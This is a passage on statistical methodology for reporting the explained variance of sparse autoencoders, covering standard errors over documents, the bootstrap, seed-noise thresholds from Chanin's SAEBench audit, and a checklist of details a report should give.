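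A standard error should treat documents as the units for the same reason. Let $E_g$ be the squared error in document $g$, $T_g$ the squared distances of its tokens from the dataset mean, $G$ the number of documents, and $T$ the total sum of squares. Then

$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \big(E_g - \text{FVU} \cdot T_g\big)^2}.$$

If each of the four tokens were its own document, the standard error would be 0.07. An alternative is the bootstrap, which doesn't require running the model again if the four running totals are saved for each document. Each of a thousand or so repetitions draws documents at random with replacement, adds up their totals, and recomputes the score. Neither method accounts for outliers that the sample missed, so the true uncertainty may be far larger if a few tokens contribute most of the variance.

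Two SAEs scored on the same tokens have the same denominator, and much of the sampling noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The standard error of this difference is computed from the differences in $E_g$ between the two SAEs, and is usually much smaller than the standard error of either score.

In the audit of SAEBench, Chanin measured a different kind of noise by running each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. (The factor is 2.776, from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, times $\sqrt{2}$.) This threshold was 0.008 for one test of how well a few latents predict a concept, and 0.083 for a version of Targeted Probe Perturbation where the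 average score was only 0.094.

The audit gives no such figure for explained variance. Computing explained variance doesn't involve training probes or picking random latents, so a rerun on the same tokens should return the same score. Karvonen and colleagues made reproducibility a requirement for every metric in the suite. But a rerun on the same tokens repeats the same sampling error, so matching scores don't mean the result would hold on other text.

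Chanin's rule becomes useful here if each of the five runs uses a separate sample of text, because averaging over several samples lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, the threshold is about $2.3\,s$ with three samples per SAE and $1.5\,s$ with five, although the paper gives lower values, 1.6 and 1.0.

Explained variance can detect small differences between SAEs when it is computed on the same tokens. Chanin compared four SAEs during training and divided the spread between them by each metric's fluctuation between checkpoints. The ratio was 14.2 for both explained variance and mean squared error, 5.4–6.6 for the best of the probing tests, and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Explained variance also ranked a second set of four very similar SAEs in the same order for all three training seeds.

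### What to report

A complete report of the score fits in two sentences. The numbers in this example are invented:

> The layer 12 residual-stream SAE, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, had an FVE of 0.80 (standard error 0.01 over documents) on 2,000,000 tokens from 4,000 held-out documents of The Pile. The context length was 1,024, and the input included the start-of-text token, but special tokens were not scored. The FVE was computed on raw activations as one minus the ratio of the summed squared error to the summed squared distance from the mean of the same tokens. The mean squared error per token was 30, the total variance was 150, $r$ was 0.8, and the first principal component accounted for 15% of the variance.

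It contains the following items:

- **The autoencoder:** the model and layer, the number of latents, and L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, together with comparable baselines, so that an improvement at one sparsity isn't mistaken for a general one.
- **The data:** the text, the numbers of tokens and documents, and the context length.
- **The tokens scored:** which ones the evaluation leaves out, and whether a start-of-text token is in the input. Chanin's training runs, for example, put the token in the input but exclude special tokens from the activations.
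- **The scale:** raw activations, or the exact rescaling.
- **The formula:** the baseline, whose mean it is, what the code sums before dividing, and whether constant errors count.
- **The uncertainty:** a standard error, and the units it treats as independent.
- **The figures for conversion:** mean squared error, total variance, $r$, and the share of the first principal component.

If a library computed the score, its version belongs in the report too, but it can't replace the formula.

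The caption and note to Li's main table include much of this information. They define FVU as summed squared error divided by summed squared deviation from the mean, and state that the sample is 512 held-out positions from The Pile's validation file and that the ranges cover eight runs. They don't specify which data the mean comes from, which would matter little for 512 unrelated positions. They also don't give a standard error, and that omission would matter more. The table lists FVUs of 0.125 and 0.126 for public layer 3 SAEs on two versions of Pythia-70M, but the shift between Li's own two samples at that layer was almost four times that difference.
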